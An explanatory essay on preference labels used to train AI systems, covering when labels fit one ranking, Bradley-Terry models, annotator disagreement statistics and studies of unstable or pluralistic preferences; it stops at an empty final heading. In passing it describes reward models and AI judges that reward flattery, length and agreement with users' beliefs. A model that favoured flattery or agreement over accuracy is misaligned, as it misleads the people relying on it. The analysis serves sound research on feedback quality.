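# Noisy, disagreeing and model-generated preference labels, and when they fit no single ordering

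## What must be true for preference labels to describe one ordering?

A preference label records which of two outputs a judge found better for a given prompt, or that the judge found them equally good. The outputs usually come from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the prompt is the request the model answered. The judge may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user, an expert who applies written rules, or another language model. Developers use preference labels to train and test AI systems, and they usually treat the labels as noisy readings of one underlying ranking of the outputs from best to worst.

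Whether a set of labels can describe such a ranking is an old question with a precise mathematical answer. Economists and philosophers studied it for individual choices, and statisticians for tournaments and other paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method that made these labels common, traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

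### Making and using a preference label

Suppose a user prompts a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. One response, which begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows the rule, and another, which begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", does not. A judge who reads both against the prompt picks the one that follows the rule. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make one preference label. The poems come from a book by Lambert, who uses them to show that developers can sometimes produce a label without a judge. They run the same model with and without the rule in the prompt, then mark the poem that follows the rule as the better one. The stored prompt must include the rule, because otherwise the record would not show the reason for the choice.

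A preference label only compares two responses, so the chosen one may be wrong as long as it is less wrong than the other. Collection forms often ask for more detail. A common five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and Arena, a public site for comparing models, also lets users declare a tie. Some early work on language models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Lambert notes that in this work, as in others, the researchers reduced each answer to a binary signal before training, so the training data didn't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

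Developers use preference labels in training mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each output one number, so that the outputs preferred in the labels get higher numbers. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because each output gets one number, the reward model ranks all possible outputs for a prompt, including many that no judge compared.

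To test a reward model or a model judge, developers score it against a reference ordering, which is a ranking or a set of pairwise labels that they have set aside. A model judge is a language model asked to pick the better of two outputs or to score them. The simplest test counts the pairs on which the judge's choice matches the reference label, while other measures compare whole rankings.

Model judges also supply preference labels. Human data can cost a project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use feedback from AI models instead. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data used to train the latest models comes from people rather than other models.

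### When scores can represent preferences

A preference relation records whether a judge considers one item in a set at least as good as another. If A is at least as good as B, but B is not at least as good as A, the judge prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the two tie. The relation is complete if, for every pair, the judge either prefers one item or calls a tie. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

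The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the theorem that a finite set of items can be ranked by scores that reproduce the preferences if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Scores reproduce the preferences when the preferred item in each pair has the higher score and tied items have equal scores.

A simple count produces such scores. Each item gets one point for every item in the set, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, then A gets three points, B gets two and C gets one. If the judge instead calls B and C a tie, A still gets three and the other two get two each. The count works for larger sets because of transitivity. If the judge prefers A to B, then A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A gets every point that B gets. A also gets a point for itself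 that B does not get, so A scores higher.

Now suppose that the judge's preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. To match them, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which would make A's score higher than itself. The count described above gives each item two points, a three-way tie that contradicts all three preferences. A larger or better-trained reward model cannot fit all three either, as long as it gives each output a single number.

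A careful judge can have a sensible reason for each preference and still produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry describes a person choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and she likes the other balls equally. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one.

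Language models' choices can form cycles too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave several models dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

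Ties can break transitivity without any cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a taster calls every neighbouring pair a tie. Transitivity would then require a tie between the first and last cups, which taste quite different. Similarly, an annotator who is allowed ties could mark neighbouring responses as tied in a long series where each is very slightly worse than the one before, but still prefer the first to the last. Scores can still describe such labels if one response counts as preferred only when its score exceeds the other's by more than some threshold.

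Philosophers disagree about whether preferences ought to be transitive. The best-known argument that they should be is the money pump. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with the original item and less money. Critics reply that different features can reasonably matter in different comparisons, as when a buyer compares two cars by speed and another two by safety. Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it concerns what a single rational agent should prefer, and doesn't show that the labels in a dataset, which may come from hundreds of people, are transitive.

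### Adding chance

The theorem deals with fixed preferences, but real labels vary. Two annotators may disagree about the same pair, and one annotator may answer differently on another day. Statisticians therefore model how often one item wins. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, and the most common kind of reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes its name. Each item has a score s, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

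P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The size of a gap now matters, unlike in the counting example, where scores of 100, 2 and 1 would have described the judge's preferences as well as 3, 2 and 1 did.

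Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. This penalty is about 0.31 when the preferred response scores higher by 1, and about 1.31 when it scores lower by 1. Training reduces the penalty by raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

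The Bradley-Terry model requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. Statisticians call this condition strong stochastic transitivity. It holds in the model because score gaps add up and a larger gap always means a higher win rate. For example, if A scores 1 above B and B scores 0.5 above C, then A scores 1.5 above C. A then beats B about 73% of the time, B beats C about 62% of the time, and A beats C about 82% of the time.

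Suppose instead that A beats C in only 65% of the labels, with enough labels to rule out a fluke. A still usually beats B, B usually beats C and A usually beats C, so the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. But no Bradley-Terry scores can produce those rates, because 65% is below 73%. Labels can therefore agree with one ranking, pair by pair, and still not behave like noisy readings of it. If A beat C only 40% of the time, the majority preferences would form a cycle, and no ranking would agree with all of them.

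Replacing the logistic function does not remove the condition. The older Thurstone model uses the normal distribution instead. Chawla and colleagues point out that strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever a judge chooses by comparing two fixed scores, each with independent random error from the same distribution. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016) dropped the formula and required only a form of stochastic transitivity. This gives a much broader class of models that includes Bradley-Terry and Thurstone as special cases. All of these models assume a single ranking behind the data.

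Real comparisons can violate that assumption badly. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) applies a statistical model that doesn't require a global ranking to professional matches in the video game StarCraft II. In the version that predicted results best, more than 70% of the triples of players broke stochastic transitivity. In such a triple, one player does worse than another against the third, yet wins most of the matches between the two. Lee and Chen attribute this to the game's many strategies, some of which do well against particular opponents and poorly against others. The figure comes from a model fitted to one game, so it doesn't measure how often preference labels behave this way, but it does show that a single strength score can be a poor summary when success depends on several skills.

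### Four ways in which labels fail

In the mildest case, one ordering exists but random errors make some labels contradict it, as when an annotator who prefers A clicks on B by mistake. The Bradley-Terry model suits this case if the errors are independent and become rarer as the score gap between the outputs grows. More labels then solve the problem. With a score gap of 1, a single label is wrong about 27% of the time, the majority of five labels about 12% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 1% of the time.

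Judges with a consistent bias produce labels that fit a single ordering, but the wrong one. If a judge always picks the longer response, its labels are perfectly transitive, so they pass every test of consistency and a reward model can fit them closely. Collecting more of these labels only makes the wrong ordering more certain. Lambert lists a preference for length among several biases common in preference data. Judges may also give too much weight to the opening of a response, or reward flattery and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. To find such a bias, a developer needs evidence about quality that does not come from the same judges.

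Other comparisons are missing or have no defined answer, as when the instructions ask for both honesty and kindness, and one response is more honest while the other is kinder. Fifty outputs make 1,225 pairs, and most projects label only some of the possible pairs. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, their labels leave the order of A and C open, and the reward model extrapolates from other examples. More labels would settle that order, but they would not help a judge who has no view to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

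Forcing a choice hides such gaps because it produces a label even when the judge has no preference. Chawla and colleagues found that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. To allow for this, they assumed that some of the choices are fair coin tosses and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If half of the choices are coin tosses and the judge picks one option 73% of the time in the other half, that option is chosen about 62% of the time overall, so a judge who often has no preference looks much like one with a weak preference.

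A dataset can also mix several orderings. For example, half of the annotators may want short answers and the other half thorough ones. The pooled labels then split evenly, as they would if every annotator were indifferent. Chawla and colleagues propose that a single language model's choices can also mix orderings, because the model learned from text by millions of authors with incompatible values.

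A mixture of annotators with different rankings can violate the Bradley-Terry model with only three outputs. Suppose 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, the other 40% rank them C, A, B, and nobody makes a mistake. Everyone prefers A to B, while 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C every time. More labels from the same annotators would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but would not make the Bradley-Terry model fit better. In other mixtures, the majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator has a consistent ranking.

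## How much do human annotators disagree, and over what?

Annotators' labels can conflict because annotators want different things or because they make mistakes. Researchers usually start by measuring how often annotators disagree. The result depends on which statistic they use, whether annotators could declare a tie, and which labels the researchers discarded before measuring.

### Measuring agreement

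The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Its weakness is that two people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, c:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Researchers calculate c from how often each annotator used each label. It is how often the two would match if both had assigned their labels to the items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

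Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, but two annotators disagree less when one prefers A and the other calls a tie than when one prefers A and the other prefers B. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels on the scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

In the table below, two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses and can choose A, B or a tie. They agree on 80 pairs in every row.

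| Labels each annotator gave (A / tie / B) | The 20 disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 20 / 40 | All between a tie and a preference | 80% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | All between A and B | 80% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 10 between a tie and A, 10 between A and B | 80% | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In the first two rows, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 36%, so kappa is 44/64, or 0.69. In the third row, both annotators choose A so often that chance agreement is 66%, and kappa falls to 0.41. Weighted kappa differs between the first two rows because it gives a disagreement a weight of 1 when one annotator marks a tie and the other a preference, and a weight of 4 when their preferences are opposite.

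When annotators nearly always give the same label, kappa can be very low despite almost perfect agreement. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use what they remember about a user's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%.

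The opposite problem is more common with preference labels, where an agreement rate can look respectable but be little better than chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two annotators agreed 56% of the time. If annotators pick each option equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 56% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.12. The paper reports a value of 0.118 for Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that works with any number of annotators.

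### Opposite choices in two datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what annotators disagree about in two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both datasets had been published with only combined labels, and the team obtained and released each annotator's labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and could declare a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each, who scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other and counted a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

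They then looked for diverging preferences, meaning pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them did so more than slightly. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The quadratic-weighted kappa was low, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Pairs with a significant preference on both sides made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, so in most of MultiPref's diverging pairs at least one side had only a slight preference.

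The 39% and 24% are higher than the rates at which two annotators would disagree, because the more people judge a pair, the more likely it is that one of them dissents. Suppose all annotators agree on which response is better, but each picks the wrong one 10% of the time by accident. Four annotators would then split on about 34% of pairs, and three annotators on 27%. This example ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but it produces rates close to the real ones without any difference in taste. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to read the responses to find out whether tastes differed.

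They examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs, and one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
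| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Earlier research had found that annotators as a group favor longer responses, but individuals evidently differ in how much detail they want. Other disagreements arose from prompts with more than one reasonable reading. When asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself as a server and another started to imitate one.

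The causes of disagreement vary with the prompts. Disagreements over safety and over which of two refusals was better were common in MultiPref but did not appear in HelpSteer2. This is probably largely because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a collection made to test whether models behave harmlessly.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements.

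The overlap between causes weakens this claim a little. The percentages for each dataset add up to about 160%, so a pair counted under verbosity may also contain an error. But the researchers noticed errors in only 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs, which leaves at least three quarters in each dataset without a noticed error.

A more serious problem is that the list has no category for annotators' own mistakes, such as misreading the prompt or clicking on the wrong response. The errors in the table are mistakes in the responses, such as a false statement about mathematics. If a careless annotator picks the worse of two responses, and one is much longer, a researcher could easily attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Most pairs of responses differ in length, format or tone, so a plausible cause is nearly always available. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes only in diverging pairs.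 If they had also applied the list to pairs on which annotators agreed, they could have checked whether large differences in length are more common where annotators diverge.

The researchers also sometimes disagreed about the causes. When three of them classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. These kappas count two answers as matching only if they list exactly the same causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which they set to give partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is only moderate, even though the researchers had designed the categories themselves. The samples are also small. Zhang and colleagues do not state which sample the percentages come from, but even with 100 pairs, the 24% for errors in HelpSteer2 would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

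Finally, the researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from the responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to write a reason for each preference between HelpSteer2's responses. Written reasons are more direct evidence than inferred ones, although people may invent a good reason for a hasty choice.

Asking annotators to review their labels is a better way to find mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they explained each label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake, but if they stand by it, the disagreement is probably real. A later analysis of the same data, *Human Label Variation as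 Stable Signal* (2026), found kappas of only 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of annotators, and some annotators used certain labels much more than others. These labels describe pairs of sentences, but the same review would work for preferences between responses.

Asking annotators the same question twice would also help, since people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a statistical analysis of how physicians judged AI answers to health questions, left about 82% of the variation in their judgments unexplained. Because no physician evaluated the same case twice, the researchers could not separate stable personal reactions from changes between occasions.

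*Diverging Preferences* therefore makes a good case that differences in taste are common, since many of the diverging pairs offer a real choice between styles or readings of the prompt, but it does not establish what share of the conflicting labels comes from taste. Whether a disagreement comes from taste matters for training because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tend to favor one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agree.

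### Ties and filtering

In many disagreements, one annotator calls a tie and another picks a winner, so agreement figures depend on how researchers treat ties. In the part of MultiPref used for *ResponseRank* (2025), a method of training reward models, 26% of the labels were ties. Ties tend to occur where preferences are weak. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate was 21% among comparisons whose non-tie votes were close to even, and it fell as the margin between those votes grew. Dropping ties before measuring agreement therefore removes many of the hardest comparisons.

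Another option is to forbid ties, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* does. To make annotators look closely at small differences, it offered six answers, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus an option to call neither response valid. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose separate helpfulness scores were equal.

Even so, the weighted kappa of the raw labels was only 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. For example, four annotators might give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favor the first response. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the researchers would discard the pair. This step removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. The researchers also dropped the 22% of pairs whose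 average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

Some of this increase is automatic, because keeping the three closest of four or five labels would raise kappa even if every annotator had answered at random. Filtering may remove careless labels, but it also removes thoughtful minority views and the pairs on which people differ most. The kappa of 0.878 describes only the labels that were kept, so it is weak evidence of how much a new group of annotators would agree on the original pairs.

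The same caution applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent datasets, in which more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions labelled 40,476 pairs. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, ranging from 0.857 for pairs in languages other than English to 0.897 for code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited specialists for science, code and other languages, and they attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. But they used the same method of keeping the three closest labels, so we can't tell from the final figure how much the specialists contributed.

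Agreement varies widely across smaller recent studies. In *TaP* (2025), which generated preference data with language models, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, with ties allowed. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared dialogues between AI caregivers and people with dementia, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 on 400 pairs. In the persuasion study described earlier, agreement was barely above chance. Differences in subject matter probably explain part of this range, but the studies also used different scales, instructions and annotators.

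Most datasets also have too few labels per pair to show how divided people are. If three annotators split two to one, the wider population could be evenly divided or nearly unanimous. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, which gives a much better chance of telling a lone dissenter from an even split.

### Do experts agree more?

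An early comparison suggested that trained and untrained annotators rarely reach opposite conclusions. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave 209 pairs of responses to a group of highly educated staff who had completed several rounds of annotation training and to a group hired from the general public. Each group rated the first response in each pair as better than, the same as or worse than the second.

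The two groups gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and opposite labels to only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group called it a tie and the other did not. When the researchers counted only labels of better or worse, the groups agreed on 77% of pairs and gave opposite labels to 6.5%. That leaves 16.5% unaccounted for, so the smaller sample apparently still included pairs that one group had called a tie.

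The 4.5% and the 39% of diverging pairs in MultiPref measure different things. Yan and colleagues compared one label from each group, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for any conflict among four individuals. Yan and colleagues also don't report agreement within each group, so it is unclear whether training made annotators more consistent or whether the two groups differed any more than two halves of the same group would.

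Expertise does not guarantee agreement. Two of the four annotators for every pair in MultiPref had a graduate degree in a relevant field, yet the dataset's kappa is only 0.268. Agreement was also low among mental health specialists. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models on eight factors, using a shared rubric. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

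Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues interviewed the raters about their reasons. The psychiatrists described different but coherent approaches, which emphasized safety, keeping the patient engaged, or the patient's culture. This is stronger evidence that the disagreement was not carelessness, although it comes from only three people explaining ratings they had already given.

The psychiatrists gave ratings, though, and ratings can differ even when preferences agree. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A psychiatrist who scores every response a point lower than a colleague still ranks the responses in the same order. Direct comparisons would remove the disagreement caused by strictness, but probably not the part that comes from different views of good care.

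### Accepting more than one answer

A preference label does not record whether the annotator would also have accepted the other response. Suppose someone asks when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. An annotator might choose either date and still accept the other.

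Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use this example to argue that picking one winner hides other answers that people also support. They tested this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses from different language models. Each participant marked every response as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. Participants could accept all three or none, and didn't have to name a favorite. The researchers later chose the response that the most participants had accepted as the single winner.

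Participants accepted more than one response on 225 of 321 occasions (70%), and all three responses on 85. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants, so choosing one winner would discard a response that most participants found acceptable.

Generous marking alone would produce these figures, so they do not show hidden agreement about which alternatives deserved support. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, they would have accepted more than one response about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The study's figures are almost the same.

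Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants accepted every response. They found no link between how many responses a participant accepted and how often that participant sided with the majority, but with only 20 participants they could easily have missed one. The participants' written reasons are more convincing evidence against this. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three participants who judged it accepted a response with practical advice. Two of them also accepted a response that gave more weight to competing views, because it balanced moral principle with career obligations.

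The researchers also argue that picking a winner misrepresents how much support each response has. The responses labelled A won on 57 prompts and those labelled C on only 14, although a majority accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73. But on 44 of the 107 prompts, responses tied for most accepted, so some arbitrary rule had to choose the winner. If that rule favored A, it would explain part of A's lead in wins.

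The study shows that two annotators who choose opposite responses may each be willing to accept the other's choice. In a set of pairwise labels, they look the same as two annotators who each find the other's choice unacceptable. The study does not show that a forced choice would have been arbitrary, because a participant might find both responses acceptable and still clearly prefer one.

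## Do annotators hold stable preferences to report?

Most methods for handling conflicting labels assume that each label reflects a real preference of its annotator. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. If an annotator had no preference between two responses, a better method of combining labels cannot recover one.

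Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. They are more worried about questions of value, such as whether a response is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories, which draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions.

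A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to measure.

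A constructed preference is one a person works out when asked, using whatever features of the question stand out. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ordering in mind and build their preferences as they answer. Such an answer still partly reflects what the person cares about, but a different format or wording might have produced a different answer.

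A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or in how the annotator did it, such as misreading a response or misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and to fit the person's related opinions and actual choices. It can still waver a little if the person has not settled on a view.

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each category differently. They would drop or downweight non-attitudes, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the form or screen the annotators where they find artifacts. They would train on genuine preferences, including those that conflict because people have different values.

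A stable label can still be invalid. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal that they are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups for this problem.

### Different scores from the same annotator

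The evidence comes from two datasets of ratings, not pairwise choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

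Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same annotator had seen, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, which suggests that inconsistency is not confined to a few careless people.

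Both counts include reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt and the same response. Nearly all of the other 71 had the same prompt but different responses, which an annotator may have good reason to score differently.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of these, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

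The rates also depend on which pairs the researchers count and where they set the threshold. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity setting, 55% of them inconsistent, but doesn't explain why the main analysis has only 683. In another check on a large set of pairs, the researchers replaced the 15-point threshold with two standard deviations of each annotator's score differences, and the share of inconsistent pairs fell from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

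The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent provide better evidence. On these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The two requests seem too similar in harm to justify that gap.

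The prompts in another of the three pairs are less clearly equivalent. Both asked how to find weaknesses in a piece of software, but only one added "without exploiting them". The researchers elsewhere treat a stated safe purpose as a reason for a lower harm score, so an annotator who did the same here may not have been reacting to superficial wording.

### Rating the same greeting 10, 50 and 100

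For the strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once. They found 44 pairs of ratings that differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 on average, and assigned each pair to one of the four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
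| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response that agreed with a user's political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 pairs for their differing scores and do not say how many repeated ratings were close together. Annotators would look very unreliable if the 44 pairs came from 50 repeats, but quite steady if they came from 1,000.

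The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment, because the data do not show what the annotators were thinking. To identify a non-attitude, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. A greeting fails that test almost by definition, so it means little that all 18 pairs with generic content were classed as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

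PRISM's design may also explain some of the gaps. Participants received up to four models' responses to their opening message, and in later turns they rated two responses from a single model. If they used the slider to compare the responses in front of them, the same greeting could get 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones. Their preferences between responses could then be stable even though their scores varied. Some of the repeats may be identical responses shown side by side in one turn. Kirk and colleagues also warn that rating on a scale is more demanding than choosing and makes each person's answers noisier.

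### Effects on combined labels

Inconsistent answers do more damage if they err more often in one direction than the other, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue they do in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If they are right, including the less consistent annotators makes prompts look safer than they otherwise would.

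This analysis measures consistency differently. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same annotator's ratings at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.

The prompts within a theme differ, so their scores should vary. Suppose one annotator gives 95 to every prompt about self-injury, while another gives 20 to a request for safety information and 95 to a request for instructions. Unless their other ratings offset the difference, the first annotator will count as more consistent, although the second is making a sensible distinction. Annotators who consider almost everything in a theme harmful will tend to give high scores that vary little, which may explain part of the 13-point gap.

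The researchers also tested whether removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. According to the main text, filtering out the less consistent half flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports flips for 17 prompts with only the more consistent annotators and for 11 with only the less consistent ones, but does not show how the 18.6% was calculated.

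When one half of the annotators scores 13 points higher than the other, removing the lower-scoring half inevitably pushes some borderline prompts over 50 and flips their verdicts. That does not make the new verdicts more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Objections and replies

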